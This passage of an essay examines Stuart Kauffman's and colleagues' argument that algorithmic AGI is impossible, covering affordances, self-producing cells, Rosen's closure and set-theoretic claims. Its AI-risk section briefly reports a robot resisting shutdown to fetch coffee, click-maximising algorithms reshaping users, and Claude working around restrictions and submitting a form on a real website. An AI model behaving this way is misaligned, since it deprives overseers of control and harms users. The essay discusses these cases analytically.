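# Stuart Kauffman's biological argument against algorithmic artificial general intelligence

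## Who Kauffman is and why he says evolution follows no predictive law

Stuart Kauffman (born 1939) is an American theoretical biologist who argues that no computer program can have the general intelligence of a living organism. His reasons come from evolution. Organisms keep finding new uses for the things around them and for the parts of their own bodies, nobody can list those uses in advance, and a program, he says, can work only with what its makers have defined for it. He gave the fullest statement of this in a paper with Andrea Roli, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, and Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reason from four premises:

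1. A general intelligence must be able to find and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can state in advance how many affordances there are, or of what kinds.
3. An algorithm cannot go beyond its ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that it can represent.
4. Only organisms have goals of their own, and where there are no goals there are no affordances.

They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is out of reach for AI research as long as that research relies on algorithms.

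An affordance is a way an agent could use something to reach a goal, or an obstacle to reaching it. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the 1960s. For example, a step affords climbing, and a locked door keeps out someone who wants to come in. The authors define an algorithm as any process that can run on a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a programmable computer. This includes processes that never halt, and neural networks as well as hand-written rules.

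Roli and colleagues define AGI by a list of abilities that Herbert Roitblat drew up in 2020: reasoning and solving problems, learning, making inferences, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one has learned. This is a stricter standard than doing most of what people can do. A program could beat every human expert at every task and still fail to meet it, because someone else had chosen the tasks. Roli and colleagues accept this, since they expect that algorithms may yet produce "powerful AI systems endowed with quite impressive and general abilities".

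### From gene networks to the adjacent possible

Kauffman earned his medical degree in San Francisco in 1968. A year later he published a model of how genes switch one another on and off. Each gene is either on or off, and a randomly chosen rule determines its next state from the current states of a few other genes. A network of N genes has 2ᴺ possible states. Since that number is finite and the rules never change, the network must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Kauffman proposed that these cycles correspond to the cell types of the body. In 1971 he turned to the origin of life and suggested that some mixtures of molecules contain a self-sustaining (autocatalytic) set, in which the molecules speed up one another's formation. Such a set can reproduce as a whole even though no single molecule in it copies itself.

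Kauffman worked at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, from 1986 to 1997. In *The Origins of Order* (1993), he argued that self-organization may account for as much of the order in organisms as natural selection does. He joined the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle in 2013.

The gene-network models were conventional mathematics, in which the modeller lists every state the system could be in and then works out how it moves among them. Around 2000, in his book *Investigations*, Kauffman came to doubt that anyone could make such a list for evolution. In *The Adjacent Possible* (2003), he said he was "hamstrung" because a theory begins by naming its variables and he could not see how to name those of a biosphere ahead of time. The title is his term for everything that could come to exist in one step from what exists now. Once there were fish with lungs,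 the swim bladder was one step away. Each step also makes others possible, so the range of what can happen next grows as life evolves.

### The billiard table and the swim bladder

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, made this into a general argument. An entailing law lets us deduce a system's later states from its starting conditions. Their example of a system with such laws is a billiard table. Each ball has two numbers for its position and two for its momentum, so every possible state of three balls is a point in a twelve-dimensional space, which physicists call a phase space. The edges of the table fix the limits of this space. Newton's laws, written as differential equations, link the variables, and integrating the equations from the starting values gives the path of every ball.

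In Kauffman's account, the swim bladder, a sac that lets many fish hold their depth without effort, evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, the combination of air and water in the sac helped with buoyancy, and selection acted on it. Biologists call such a change of use a preadaptation or exaptation. A list of the lung's functions made beforehand would not have included buoyancy. Once the bladder existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in it. Selection had favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, and nobody could have said which of its features a future worm would depend on.

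Longo and colleagues argue from such cases that we cannot write equations of motion for evolution, because the variables that matter are functions, and new functions keep arising that we cannot prestate, or describe before they occur. Even if we had the equations, they argue, we could not solve them, because we also cannot prestate the niches that determine what survives, and these would have to play the part of the table's edges. They say that the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it. They also say that no algorithm can list the possible uses of an organism's parts, a claim that the later argument about AI would need.

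Physicists already deal with spaces that change, which is an obvious objection. The number of particles in a gas can vary, and quantum field theory allows particles to appear and vanish. The authors answer this well by pointing out that a new electron has the same properties as every other electron, so the theory already has a place for it, whereas hearing was a new kind of thing when it first evolved. They distinguish evolution from chance and chaos for the same reason. Someone who throws a die can work out the odds because they know the six outcomes, but a biologist who does not know the possible outcomes cannot assign odds to them.

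"No entailing laws" is a narrower claim than it sounds. Longo and colleagues accept that physics may fully explain how an existing heart works, and deny only that anyone could have deduced that hearts would come to exist. Kauffman also allows for other kinds of laws. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) repeats the denial but also argues for "formal cause laws", which describe what is typical of large families of systems, as his work on random gene networks did. In 2003 he was considering a law by which biospheres enter the adjacent possible about as fast as they can without destroying their own organization. Some functions also recur. Longo and colleagues mention in the 2012 paper that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar camera eyes, so a biologist who had seen the first case could have included the second in a list of possible functions. The argument requires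 only that no such list would ever be complete.

### What the protein calculation supports

Kauffman often supports the claim with arithmetic about proteins, which are chains of amino acids. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) ask how long the universe would need to make every possible protein 200 amino acids long. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible chains. The universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old. That is 10⁶⁰ Planck times of 10⁻⁴³ seconds each, which they take as the shortest time scale. If each of the universe's 10⁸⁰ particles had made one chain in every Planck time, there would have been 10⁸⁰ × 10⁶⁰ = 10¹⁴⁰ chains by now. Making all of them would take 10²⁶⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. Kauffman and Roli give 10³⁷, and the 2012 paper gives 10³⁹. Neither number follows from the figures they use, but the correct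 one is larger and so strengthens their argument.

So most complex things will never exist, and history determines which ones do. Kauffman says the universe is non-ergodic above the level of atoms, meaning that it does not pass through all its possible states. In *Book review of Stuart Kauffman* (2020), Ragnar van der Merwe, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, objects that Kauffman compares all *stable* atoms, which the universe has made, with all possible complex things, stable or not. Van der Merwe suggests that the complex things we see may be nearly all the stable ones there could be. But there are too many possible proteins for that. Even if only one chain in 10¹⁰⁰ were stable, 10¹⁶⁰ would remain, which is 10²⁰ times as many as the universe could have made.

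But we can still describe all 10²⁶⁰ chains before any of them exists, as "every string of 200 letters from an alphabet of 20." Longo and colleagues concede that possibilities can be described even if they never occur, using the example of glass. Cooling glass settles into one of a great many arrangements and never visits the rest, yet physicists describe them all in a single, stable phase space. The case for possibilities that nobody can prestate therefore has to rest on functions such as buoyancy, not on the number of possible molecules.

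### The third transition in science

Kauffman and Roli think that the failure of entailing laws in biology is as large an event as the arrival of classical physics or quantum mechanics. They posted a first version of *The Third Transition in Science* in May 2021, and a later version appeared in the journal *Interface Focus* as Kauffman and Roli (2023), *A third transition in science?*. The first transition was Newton's, and the second was the move to quantum physics. Quantum mechanics does not determine which outcome will occur, but it still requires the possible outcomes to be specified in advance. The third transition drops that requirement for living things. Kauffman and Roli infer that no theory of everything could entail all that comes to exist, and they add that no mathematics built on set theory can capture the changing space of possibilities. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected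 Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the point about final theories and denies that there could be a deductive theory of jury-rigging, which means solving problems by using objects in ways they were not made for.

Kauffman's most recent statement is an interview with the magazine *Noema* in April 2026, ahead of his book *Origins: Cosmos, Life, Mind*. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, Kauffman distinguishes a domain of entailing law from a domain of no entailing law, where possibilities are "indefinite", meaning that we cannot list them, put them in order, or deduce one from another. He sees great promise in AI for monitoring ecosystems and for balancing goals that people have stated beforehand, but says it "cannot invent or predict new phase spaces". He offers no test of that claim in the interview. He mainly supports it by remarking that we cannot deduce the use of lungs as a swim bladder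 from their use for breathing. That is true, but it supports his claim less than it seems to, because we can deduce the buoyancy of a sac of air from its volume and weight. The strength of his argument therefore depends greatly on whether we start from a thing's uses or from its physical properties.

### Physical states and purposes

John Bugbee (2007), in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, used this difference to challenge the arguments of *Investigations*. In that book, Kauffman imagines a squirrel, Gertrude, whose ugly flaps of skin turn out to work as wings when an owl attacks her. He says no one could have listed, four billion years ago, all the accidents of this sort that might happen, and concludes that we cannot prestate the possible states of a biosphere.

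Bugbee asks which states Kauffman means. If a state is an arrangement of particles, we can prestate the whole space as a very long list of positions and momenta. Kauffman must therefore mean states such as "contains flying squirrels", and then somebody has to decide which properties count. Bugbee also accuses Kauffman of confusing prediction with description. Failing to predict a path through a space is no evidence that we cannot describe the space. For example, we may be unable to predict when a chaotic tap will drip, but we know that every answer is a series of times.

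Kauffman's second argument relied on very large numbers. A row of 100 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, has 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁰. If any collection of arrangements counts as a property, the number of properties is a 1 followed by more than 10²⁹ zeros, and no computer could go through them all. Bugbee replies that one sentence can describe them all, since each is a set of strings of 100 zeros and ones. The same reply can be made to the protein calculation.

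Bugbee thinks, however, that relevance to a purpose cannot be listed. Kauffman once wedged his computer's power cord into a crack in a table so that people who tripped over it would not pull out the plug. The crack's distances from the socket and from the moon are both numbers, but no list of such numbers includes the fact that the crack is good for holding a cord. Bugbee agrees with Kauffman's conclusion for a reason he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who held that possible qualities form a continuum, which no collection of separate items can exhaust, however large. His argument depends on Peirce's metaphysics, in which the properties that come to light depend partly on the questions and interests of whoever is looking. Bugbee has people in mind and does not ask whether a machine could do the looking.

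Kauffman had granted part of this before Bugbee wrote. In 2003 he accepted that we can state the classical 6N-dimensional phase space of N particles, but said we cannot state the large-scale variables, "like wings, paramecium detectors, big brains". The 2012 paper defends the choice of those variables by arguing that thermodynamics made progress with pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring particles, so biologists are free to take functions as basic. Kauffman and Roli came closest to a direct answer in 2021, when they considered Laplace's imagined intellect, which foresees everything because it knows every force and position. They replied that they meant a "human impossibility", and that scientists cannot even know which functional items will be relevant.

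That reply defends only a narrower version of the claim. Physical law might fix the odds of every molecular event, including quantum events, while people still could not say in advance which features of its body a future organism will use. This is plausible, and it is enough to support the premise that nobody can prestate affordances, but not the larger thesis that evolution is beyond physical law. The limit also applies to people, who could not have foreseen the swim bladder any more than a program could.

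### Real possibilities and purposes in nature

Another criticism accepts Kauffman's premises and objects to their consequences. Kauffman holds that unrealized possibilities are real and have effects. In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, Van der Merwe (2023) argues that something must then determine what counts as possible, or flying spaghetti monsters would qualify as readily as swim bladders. Van der Merwe considers three answers. The first is natural law, but Kauffman says the biosphere isn't governed by it. The second is human intuition, which fails because minds are themselves products of the biosphere. The third is that nothing determines what is possible, which leaves no grounds for excluding the monsters. Kauffman could reasonably reply that physics sets the outer limits of the possible without determining what happens within them, but he would then be accepting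 Bugbee's point that there is a fixed physical space.

The other commitment is to downward causation, in which a whole acts on its own parts, and to teleology, the presence of real purposes in nature. Kauffman writes that hearts exist because organisms need them. He means this as more than shorthand for the ordinary Darwinian account, in which ancestors with better hearts left more descendants. Van der Merwe objects that Kauffman never says where the purposes come from. In a 2006 paper with the philosopher Philip Clayton, Kauffman gave five conditions for a minimal system with purposes, but one of them, that the system makes choices and acts on them, already presupposes what the conditions should explain. If Kauffman listed purely physical conditions instead, he would be offering the kind of reduction that he rejects.

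Kauffman doesn't address either critic in the 2026 interview. The case against AGI can do without the commitment to real possibilities, but the one to purposes matters a good deal, because the premise that only organisms have goals is empty if a goal is just a manner of speaking. Roli and colleagues try to explain in physical terms where goals come from, starting with how a cell builds and maintains itself as what Kauffman calls a Kantian whole.

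## Organisms, goals and whether a machine can want anything

Immanuel Kant described an organism as a being whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. A watch's gears exist for the sake of the watch, but the watch does not make them. A cell does make its own parts, and Kauffman calls anything organized in this way a Kantian whole. Roli and colleagues use the idea to explain how something as simple as a bacterium can have goals, and argue that no algorithm can.

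### How a bacterium comes to have goals

The explanation starts with constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay unchanged while it runs. For example, an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unaltered, and blood vessels direct oxygen around the body. Such structures eventually wear out, so something has to keep making them.

In a cell, constraints channel processes that in turn rebuild the constraints. Jaeger (2023) traces this circle in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Metabolism makes proteins and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The proteins fold into their working shapes only because the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain that composition by controlling what enters and leaves the cell. Roli and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a closure of constraints.

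An organism needs energy to keep itself going, and energy does useful work only when something channels its release. Burning fuel drives a piston because a cylinder confines the hot gas. People build an engine's cylinder, but a cell uses its own work to build the structures that channel its next round of work. Kauffman calls this a work-constraint cycle. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, but it lacks this cycle because it doesn't build its own wick. A cell's constraints may change from one round to the next, as long as each state of its organization grows out of the one before.

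A system like this can maintain and repair itself, but it can respond to its surroundings only once it also regulates its own boundary. A bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins and swim towards food. Its internal organization helps determine which of several possible actions it takes. Some outcomes keep the cycle going and others end it, so outcomes can now be good or bad for the bacterium. Roli and colleagues call this "the transition from matter to mattering".

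When Roli and colleagues say that a bacterium chooses, they don't imply that it has awareness, mental states or even cognition, a term they reserve for creatures with at least a primitive nervous system. The bacterium's goal is to stay alive, reproduce and flourish, and it has that goal in the sense that it can fail to achieve it. Explaining behaviour by a goal means saying which conditions help the organism reach it, and doesn't imply that a future outcome causes earlier behaviour.

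This improves on the conditions Kauffman gave with Clayton in 2006, because it specifies in physical terms what a choice consists of. A sceptic could still object that "good for the bacterium" now means only "keeps the bacterium going". Roli and colleagues could accept that, since they want an account of goals that fits within natural science.

### The textbook agent

AI researchers use the word "agent" much more loosely. In the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Roli and colleagues concede that this covers bacteria, since it leaves open what happens between sensing and acting. They object to filling that gap with an algorithm, as AI researchers usually do. An algorithmic system, they say, has no "freedom from immediacy", a phrase they take from the neuroscientists Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen.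 Its inputs entirely determine its outputs, even if in complicated and probabilistic ways. Nothing it does comes from the history of its own organization, so in their view it has no agency and no goals.

As stated, this is wrong about most programs. A program with memory computes its output from both its current input and its stored state, then updates that state, so two copies with different pasts can respond differently to the same input. A large language model has an internal history in any ordinary sense. Its billions of numerical weights carry the results of its training, and its response to a new sentence also depends on the rest of its context, including text it produced earlier.

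Roli and colleagues could count the training data and the whole earlier conversation as inputs, which would then determine the program's outputs, apart from any random numbers it draws. By the same standard, a bacterium's inputs include its genes and everything that has ever happened to it, and the bacterium looks no freer than the program.

Their argument is stronger if they mean organization and not memory. Training changes a model's weights and therefore what it writes, but the model does not make or repair the processors it runs on. Jaeger develops this difference. Hardware and software are inseparable in a cell, because the enzymes that read the genes are products of genes and work only in the fluid that the whole cell maintains. Engineers keep the two as separate as they can in a computer, so that one machine can run any program. As a result, a program spends no energy on staying in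 existence. Its users can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will work as well as before.

Jaeger also argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. Even a language model carries out a task its makers set, however abstract, such as completing phrases by finding correlations in huge datasets. He would rename the whole field "algorithmic mimicry". But, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out, calling a behaviour mimicry presupposes that it is only imitation.

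Where a goal came from does not seem to settle whose goal it is. Suppose chemists designed a bacterium and assembled it from raw chemicals, choosing every gene, including the ones that make it swim towards sugar. By Jaeger's account, it would still have its own goals because it would build and maintain itself. He predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. His argument therefore rests on self-production, and the fact that a program's goals come from outside adds little to it.

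### Whether a program can be closed in the same way

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) thought that no program could have this sort of closure. He reduced the organism to three equations:

B = f(A)  f = Φ(B)  Φ = B(f)

The first equation is metabolism, in which f, roughly the cell's enzymes, turns food A into the cell's network of molecules B. Because enzymes wear out, a repair process Φ has to make f from B. Something must then make Φ, and something else must make that, in a series that would continue without end. Rosen ended the series by having B make Φ, so that every process that makes something is itself a product of the system. He named this closure to efficient causation, and in *Life Itself* (1991) he argued that it has no computable model. Roli and colleagues regard Rosen's closure as equivalent to their own and cite him in support.

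But Mossio, Longo and Stewart found a computable solution in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009). (Longo later wrote the paper on entailing laws with Kauffman.) The equations are awkward because the same item has to be a function in one place and the input to a function in another. The lambda calculus, a formal language that can express any computation a Turing machine can do, allows this. It also contains an operator Y such that YM = M(YM) for any expression M, so setting f = YM satisfies the circular definition f = M(f). By using Y repeatedly, Mossio and colleagues obtained expressions for f, Φ and B that satisfy all three equations.

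These computations loop forever. Mossio and colleagues suggest that Rosen's proof might hold if we count only programs that halt as computable. Roli and colleagues can't use that defence, because their own definition of an algorithm includes programs that never halt.

Roli and colleagues know of this result and reply that Rosen meant only that no formal model made in advance will capture everything an organism does. He never denied, they say, that algorithms could model some or even most of it. They compare this with Gödel's proof that arithmetic contains truths which a given formal system cannot prove. Their reading of Rosen may be fair, but it weakens the case about goals, because if a program can model the closure itself, the closure as an abstract pattern cannot be what separates organisms from algorithms.

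A better answer is that a model of self-production does not produce itself. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge this too. Nobody has built a computer whose operation makes its own reading head, the part of a Turing machine that carries out the steps. They add that chaotic processes in cells may put a full model of life beyond computation, though they have no proof. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, such as cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change by fixed rules and can contain patterns that copy themselves. But he replies that such a program makes none of its own hardware. If a simulated bacterium starves, the computer is undamaged and can run the simulation again.

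### Whether goals are like rain or like chess

So a simulated bacterium does not really keep itself alive. Whether it also lacks goals depends on what a goal is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) offers a useful comparison in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he notes that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a computer running a chess program does play chess, or at least a version of it. Unlike rain, chess depends only on the moves, not on what it is made of.

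If goals are like chess, then a system has a goal whenever it steers towards some outcome and changes its methods when something gets in the way. Roli and colleagues mention a view of this kind, credited to Daniel McShea, which explains how machines could want things by goal-seeking feedback. They prefer their own account because it explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason to accept it as an account of organisms, but it shows at most that self-maintenance is one way to acquire goals. Their fourth premise is true only if it is the only way.

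Some of organisms' goals also fit badly with self-maintenance. A honeybee dies after stinging a mammal, and people give their lives for causes. Jaeger answers that most self-sacrifice benefits offspring or relatives, so natural selection can favour it, and he treats human suicide as a special case. This explains the bee's behaviour by the selection that shaped its ancestors, not by the bee's own self-maintenance. If selection can give an animal a goal that kills it, it is hard to see why training could not give a program a goal unrelated to survival. Jaeger could reply that the bee must be alive to have goals, but whether goals require life is the question in dispute.

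Self-maintenance does seem necessary for one kind of goal, in which the system itself is worse off if it fails. A chess program, for example, is not harmed when it loses a game. Researchers can write needs into a program. *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual agent that balanced needs for heat and water while moving around a simulated environment. But people chose those needs, and the program would not have been harmed if it had failed to meet them. In this sense, Roli and colleagues are probably right that present-day AI systems do not want anything.

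Whether a program has goals of its own matters more to Roli and colleagues' definition of AGI than to their argument about affordances. A program that only ever adopts other people's goals fails the definition, even if it sets itself many smaller goals along the way. But an object can be just as useful for reaching a borrowed goal, and Roli and colleagues themselves imagine "a robot whose goal it is to open coconuts". They say it could not discover how to crack one on an engine block, because it could not tell which properties of the block matter. That is a claim about what programs can find out, and it needs a separate defence.

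### Searle, enactivism and Seth

Philosophers had doubted for decades that programs could have minds. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding his answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols by their form and not by their meaning. Jaeger makes a similar claim when he calls algorithms purely syntactic. Searle's man answers perfectly, so nothing a machine does could count against Searle's argument. The argument of Roli and colleagues is much more open to evidence, because they say there are things that algorithms will never be able to do.

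Enactivism is closer to Kauffman's argument. This school of cognitive science, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched in 1991, holds that mind arises from the activity by which living things maintain themselves. Roli and colleagues borrow its notion of autopoiesis, or self-production, from earlier work by Varela and Humberto Maturana. Thompson treats a bacterium swimming towards sugar as already making sense of its world. Roli and colleagues similarly think that even bacteria must have some limited ability to make meaning, but they do not call it cognition.

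Some enactivists also rely on Rosen's proof. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that they cannot do so consistently, because Rosen assumed that we can model a living system without regard to time or to what it is made of, and enactivists reject both assumptions. The objection is also a problem for Jaeger, who cites Rosen's work while insisting that the material of a cell is inseparable from its organization.

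Not everyone who ties intelligence to life concludes that algorithms can't achieve it. Many of the editors behind *Narrow and general intelligence* think that human general intelligence comes from the need to keep a body alive in changing and often hostile conditions. Yet one of them, Sheri Markose, regards life as algorithmic. In her view, the immune system and the brain use a kind of self-reference from mathematical logic to detect tampering with the body's code. If she is right, self-maintenance does not distinguish organisms from algorithms.

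Seth starts from much the same biology as Roli and colleagues but draws a different conclusion. Every neuron works to keep itself alive, and some of its apparently spontaneous firing may serve to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. What a brain does is therefore hard to separate from what it is, which Seth takes as a reason to think that only living things are conscious. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, so a machine could be highly intelligent and feel nothing. He allows that some forms of intelligence might depend on living material in ways that no computer could simulate well enough. A reader could accept everything Roli and colleagues say about cells and still agree with Seth about what machines will be able to do.

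### What follows for the risks of AI

Many writers list AGI among the gravest threats to humanity's existence. Roli and colleagues call such fears "greatly exaggerated", reasoning that a machine that runs on algorithms will not want anything and so will not want to replace us.

They say that rules for the use of AI are urgently needed, and they see the real danger in the social changes that task-specific algorithms bring about and in people's loss of agency. "It is not Skynet, but Facebook" that will probably kill us, they write, referring to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Jaeger sees the same danger. He also wants designers to make algorithms easy to tell apart from real agents, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that counterfeit people were at least as serious a matter as counterfeit money.

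Roli and colleagues state one exception to this reassurance. Engineers might build robots or computing devices out of living cells, which would not be algorithms in their sense. An AGI of this kind could choose its own goals, and they say that it would by definition not be aligned with human interests and that people might be unable to control it. "By definition" is too strong, since other people choose their own goals and we often manage to live with them. Markose and colleagues note that conflict among agents who set their own goals is a problem at the foundations of civil society and is not peculiar to AI. The exception also shows how much the reassurance depends on the premise that having goals requires self-maintenance. If that premise were false, Roli and colleagues would have the same reason to fear an ordinary computer.

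A more serious objection is that a machine can do great harm without wanting anything in their sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), argued that the danger comes from a machine competently pursuing a badly chosen objective. People find it very hard to write down everything they care about, and a capable system may sacrifice whatever they left out. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine told to produce paperclips turns the whole Earth into them.

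Such a system would also have a reason to stay switched on. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and cannot do so if somebody turns it off. Unlike a bacterium, whose goals arise from self-preservation, the robot would protect itself only to achieve its goal, so it could resist its owners without having any stake in its own survival. Nobody has to choose the objective, because training can give a system one that its makers never intended.

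Russell illustrated this analysis with social media, which is also the authors' own example. He argued that algorithms built to maximize clicks can learn to change their users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. If a program can do that much damage without wanting anything, the absence of wanting is no reason to think that a more capable program would do less. Jaeger's further assurance, that algorithms will depend on people to carry their effects into the world, is much weaker now that AI agents operate websites and other software themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form on a real website when it should not have, with minimal real-world impact.

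Roli and colleagues' remaining reply is that no algorithm could become competent enough to be so dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to find means its designers had not thought of, against people trying to stop it. Roli and colleagues hold that a program can't find uses for things beyond those already in its ontology. Their case against existential risk therefore depends much more on the limits they place on what algorithms can discover than on whether machines want anything.

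## Whether uses that cannot be listed are beyond algorithms

Roli and colleagues argue for these limits with the example of an engine block. It is made for a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and someone could crack coconuts on one of its corners. They claim that nobody can say how many uses there are, because people may always find more, that the uses have no natural order, and that we cannot deduce one use from another. For example, the block works as a paperweight because it is heavy, but we cannot learn from its weight whether its corners are hard and sharp enough to break a coconut.

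They also argue that a program can only deduce. Its makers have to give it an ontology and rules for using that ontology, and everything the program does follows from these. It can form new combinations of the things it represents, but it cannot find a property or relation that was not at least implicit from the start. They conclude that no program can find new uses, since these do not follow from old ones.

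### What a program can deduce

Roli and colleagues themselves describe how a planning program could find that the block can crack coconuts. It would need a list of the block's properties that includes hard, sharp corners, a rule that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. The program does not have to deduce this use from the block's use as a paperweight, because both follow from the block's physical properties, just as a sac's buoyancy follows from its volume and weight. The rule is also quite general, so with a few more facts the same program could find that a kerbstone will open a walnut, even if nobody had thought of that when writing the rule.

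Roli and colleagues would say that this use was implicit in the ontology all along. They say much the same about chess programs, whose moves may surprise us but still follow from the rules and the position. But if everything a program works out counts as implicit in what its makers gave it, then "a program cannot go beyond its ontology" is true by definition, even of a program that found a thousand new uses for engine blocks. To claim more than that, they need a use outside a program's ontology that the program could never reach.

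Their analogy with toy bricks is meant to describe such a case. Toy bricks fit together only in certain ways, so anything we build from them is a combination of known parts, however many bricks we have. If we add sticky tape and a cutter, we can join the bricks at any angle and cut them into any shape. We can then no longer list the parts, and which ways of joining them are meaningful depends on our circumstances and "the whims of our creative mind". The analogy fairly describes a program whose smallest unit is the brick. But engineers' design software describes a solid by the coordinates of points on its surface, so it can represent a cut brick as easily as a whole one. Its inability to tell which shapes are worth making is a separate limitation.

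They also argue that other kinds of reasoning do not help. Induction lets us conclude from many black ravens that all ravens are black, but only if we already have the categories "raven" and "black". Abduction, or reasoning to a likely explanation, lets a driver whose car won't start infer that the battery may be dead, but only if the driver already thinks of the car as having a battery. A program that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule could become excellent at judging engine blocks as paperweights and never consider using one to crack coconuts. These arguments hold for a program with fixed categories, but it is harder to say whether they hold for programs that learn their categories.

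### The set theory version

In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli argue that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, does not apply to the emerging uses of objects. According to the axiom of extensionality, a set's members alone determine which set it is, so two different sets can never share all their members. They say the axiom fails here because nobody can prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have exactly the same uses. One definition of zero is the set of all sets that have no members. They translate this as the set of all objects that have no uses, and say that there is no such thing. They also reject the other usual definition of numbers, which requires a first item and a rule for what comes next, because they say uses have no order. For the same reason they reject the axiom of choice, which is equivalent to saying that every set has a certain kind of ordering.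 They conclude that for emerging uses there are no numbers, no equations and no calculus.

None of these steps works. Under extensionality, two sets are equal if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can prove it. For example, the set of whole numbers n greater than 2 for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers was empty long before Andrew Wiles first proved it in the 1990s. If every object has a use, then the number of useless objects is zero, so Kauffman and Roli need the number they are trying to do without. And the axiom of choice does not require an ordering to be natural. We can put known uses in alphabetical order.

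In an earlier draft, Kauffman and Roli gave a different reason for rejecting extensionality, saying that we can never rule out that a use of one object will some day be a use of another. That is true, but mathematicians deal with changing collections by adding a date. The population of London is a different set of people each year, and we can reason about its size in 2100 without knowing who will be in it.

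The best defence Kauffman and his colleagues offer is probably their comparison with intuitionistic mathematics, in which a number can be a process that unfolds in time. On this view, there may be no fact yet about uses that nobody has found. But intuitionists still use numbers, equations and algorithms, so the comparison does not support a conclusion as sweeping as theirs.

The argument is stronger if it relies on the vagueness of the word "use". Holding down a newspaper and holding down a tablecloth could count as one use or two, and nothing settles which is right. A set must have definite members, so there may be no such thing as *the* set of uses of an engine block. But the same is true of the hills of Scotland, and people count those once they have agreed on how high a hill must be. A program that has to open a coconut also needs to find only one use that works, not the set of all uses.

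Kauffman and Roli narrowed the claim during 2021. In the abstract of the January draft, they wrote that affordances "elude a formalization in mathematical terms", and in the text they argued that without set theory there could be no mathematics of affordances. The abstract of the November version rules out only theories based on sets, and Kauffman and Roli add that "perhaps new kinds of mathematics can be invented". Even in the draft, they accepted that we can model affordances within a framework fixed beforehand. Roboticists have done so for years. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021) reviews such work, including a model from 2007 that treats an affordance as a relation between objects, actions and effects. A robot using such a model might learn, for example, that pushing a ball makes it roll.

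### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed"

Roli and colleagues argue that if nobody can list the uses of an engine block in advance, "we can no longer treat them in a purely algorithmic way". But programs often deal with things that nobody has listed. A chess program plays well in positions that have never occurred before, and a short program can test whether any given number is prime, although nobody could write out all the primes. Roli and colleagues also make the stronger claim that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable, meaning that no possible program could produce it.

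The claim that no algorithm can do a certain task is mathematical, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 how to prove such a claim. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if P stops and stops if P runs forever. If we give D its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

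The proof works only because H has to answer infinitely many questions. For any finite number of questions, there is a program that simply contains the answers. Likewise, for any finite record of what an organism did, to any finite precision, there is a program that stores the record and prints it. To show that a behaviour is not computable, Roli and colleagues would have to specify a problem with infinitely many cases and prove that no program solves it, but they do not specify one.

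They could fairly object that a stored list of answers is useless to anyone who does not already have the answers, and that nobody could write such a program beforehand. But their claim was about every possible program, not only those that programmers know enough to write.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found the same gap in another argument against AGI. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) reviews a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that the brain is a complex system and that it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems well enough to build AGI. Rapaport distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that we know of no method, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second and give the halting problem as an example, but their evidence is that existing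 methods fail. They appeal to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their claim that no new mathematics will help.

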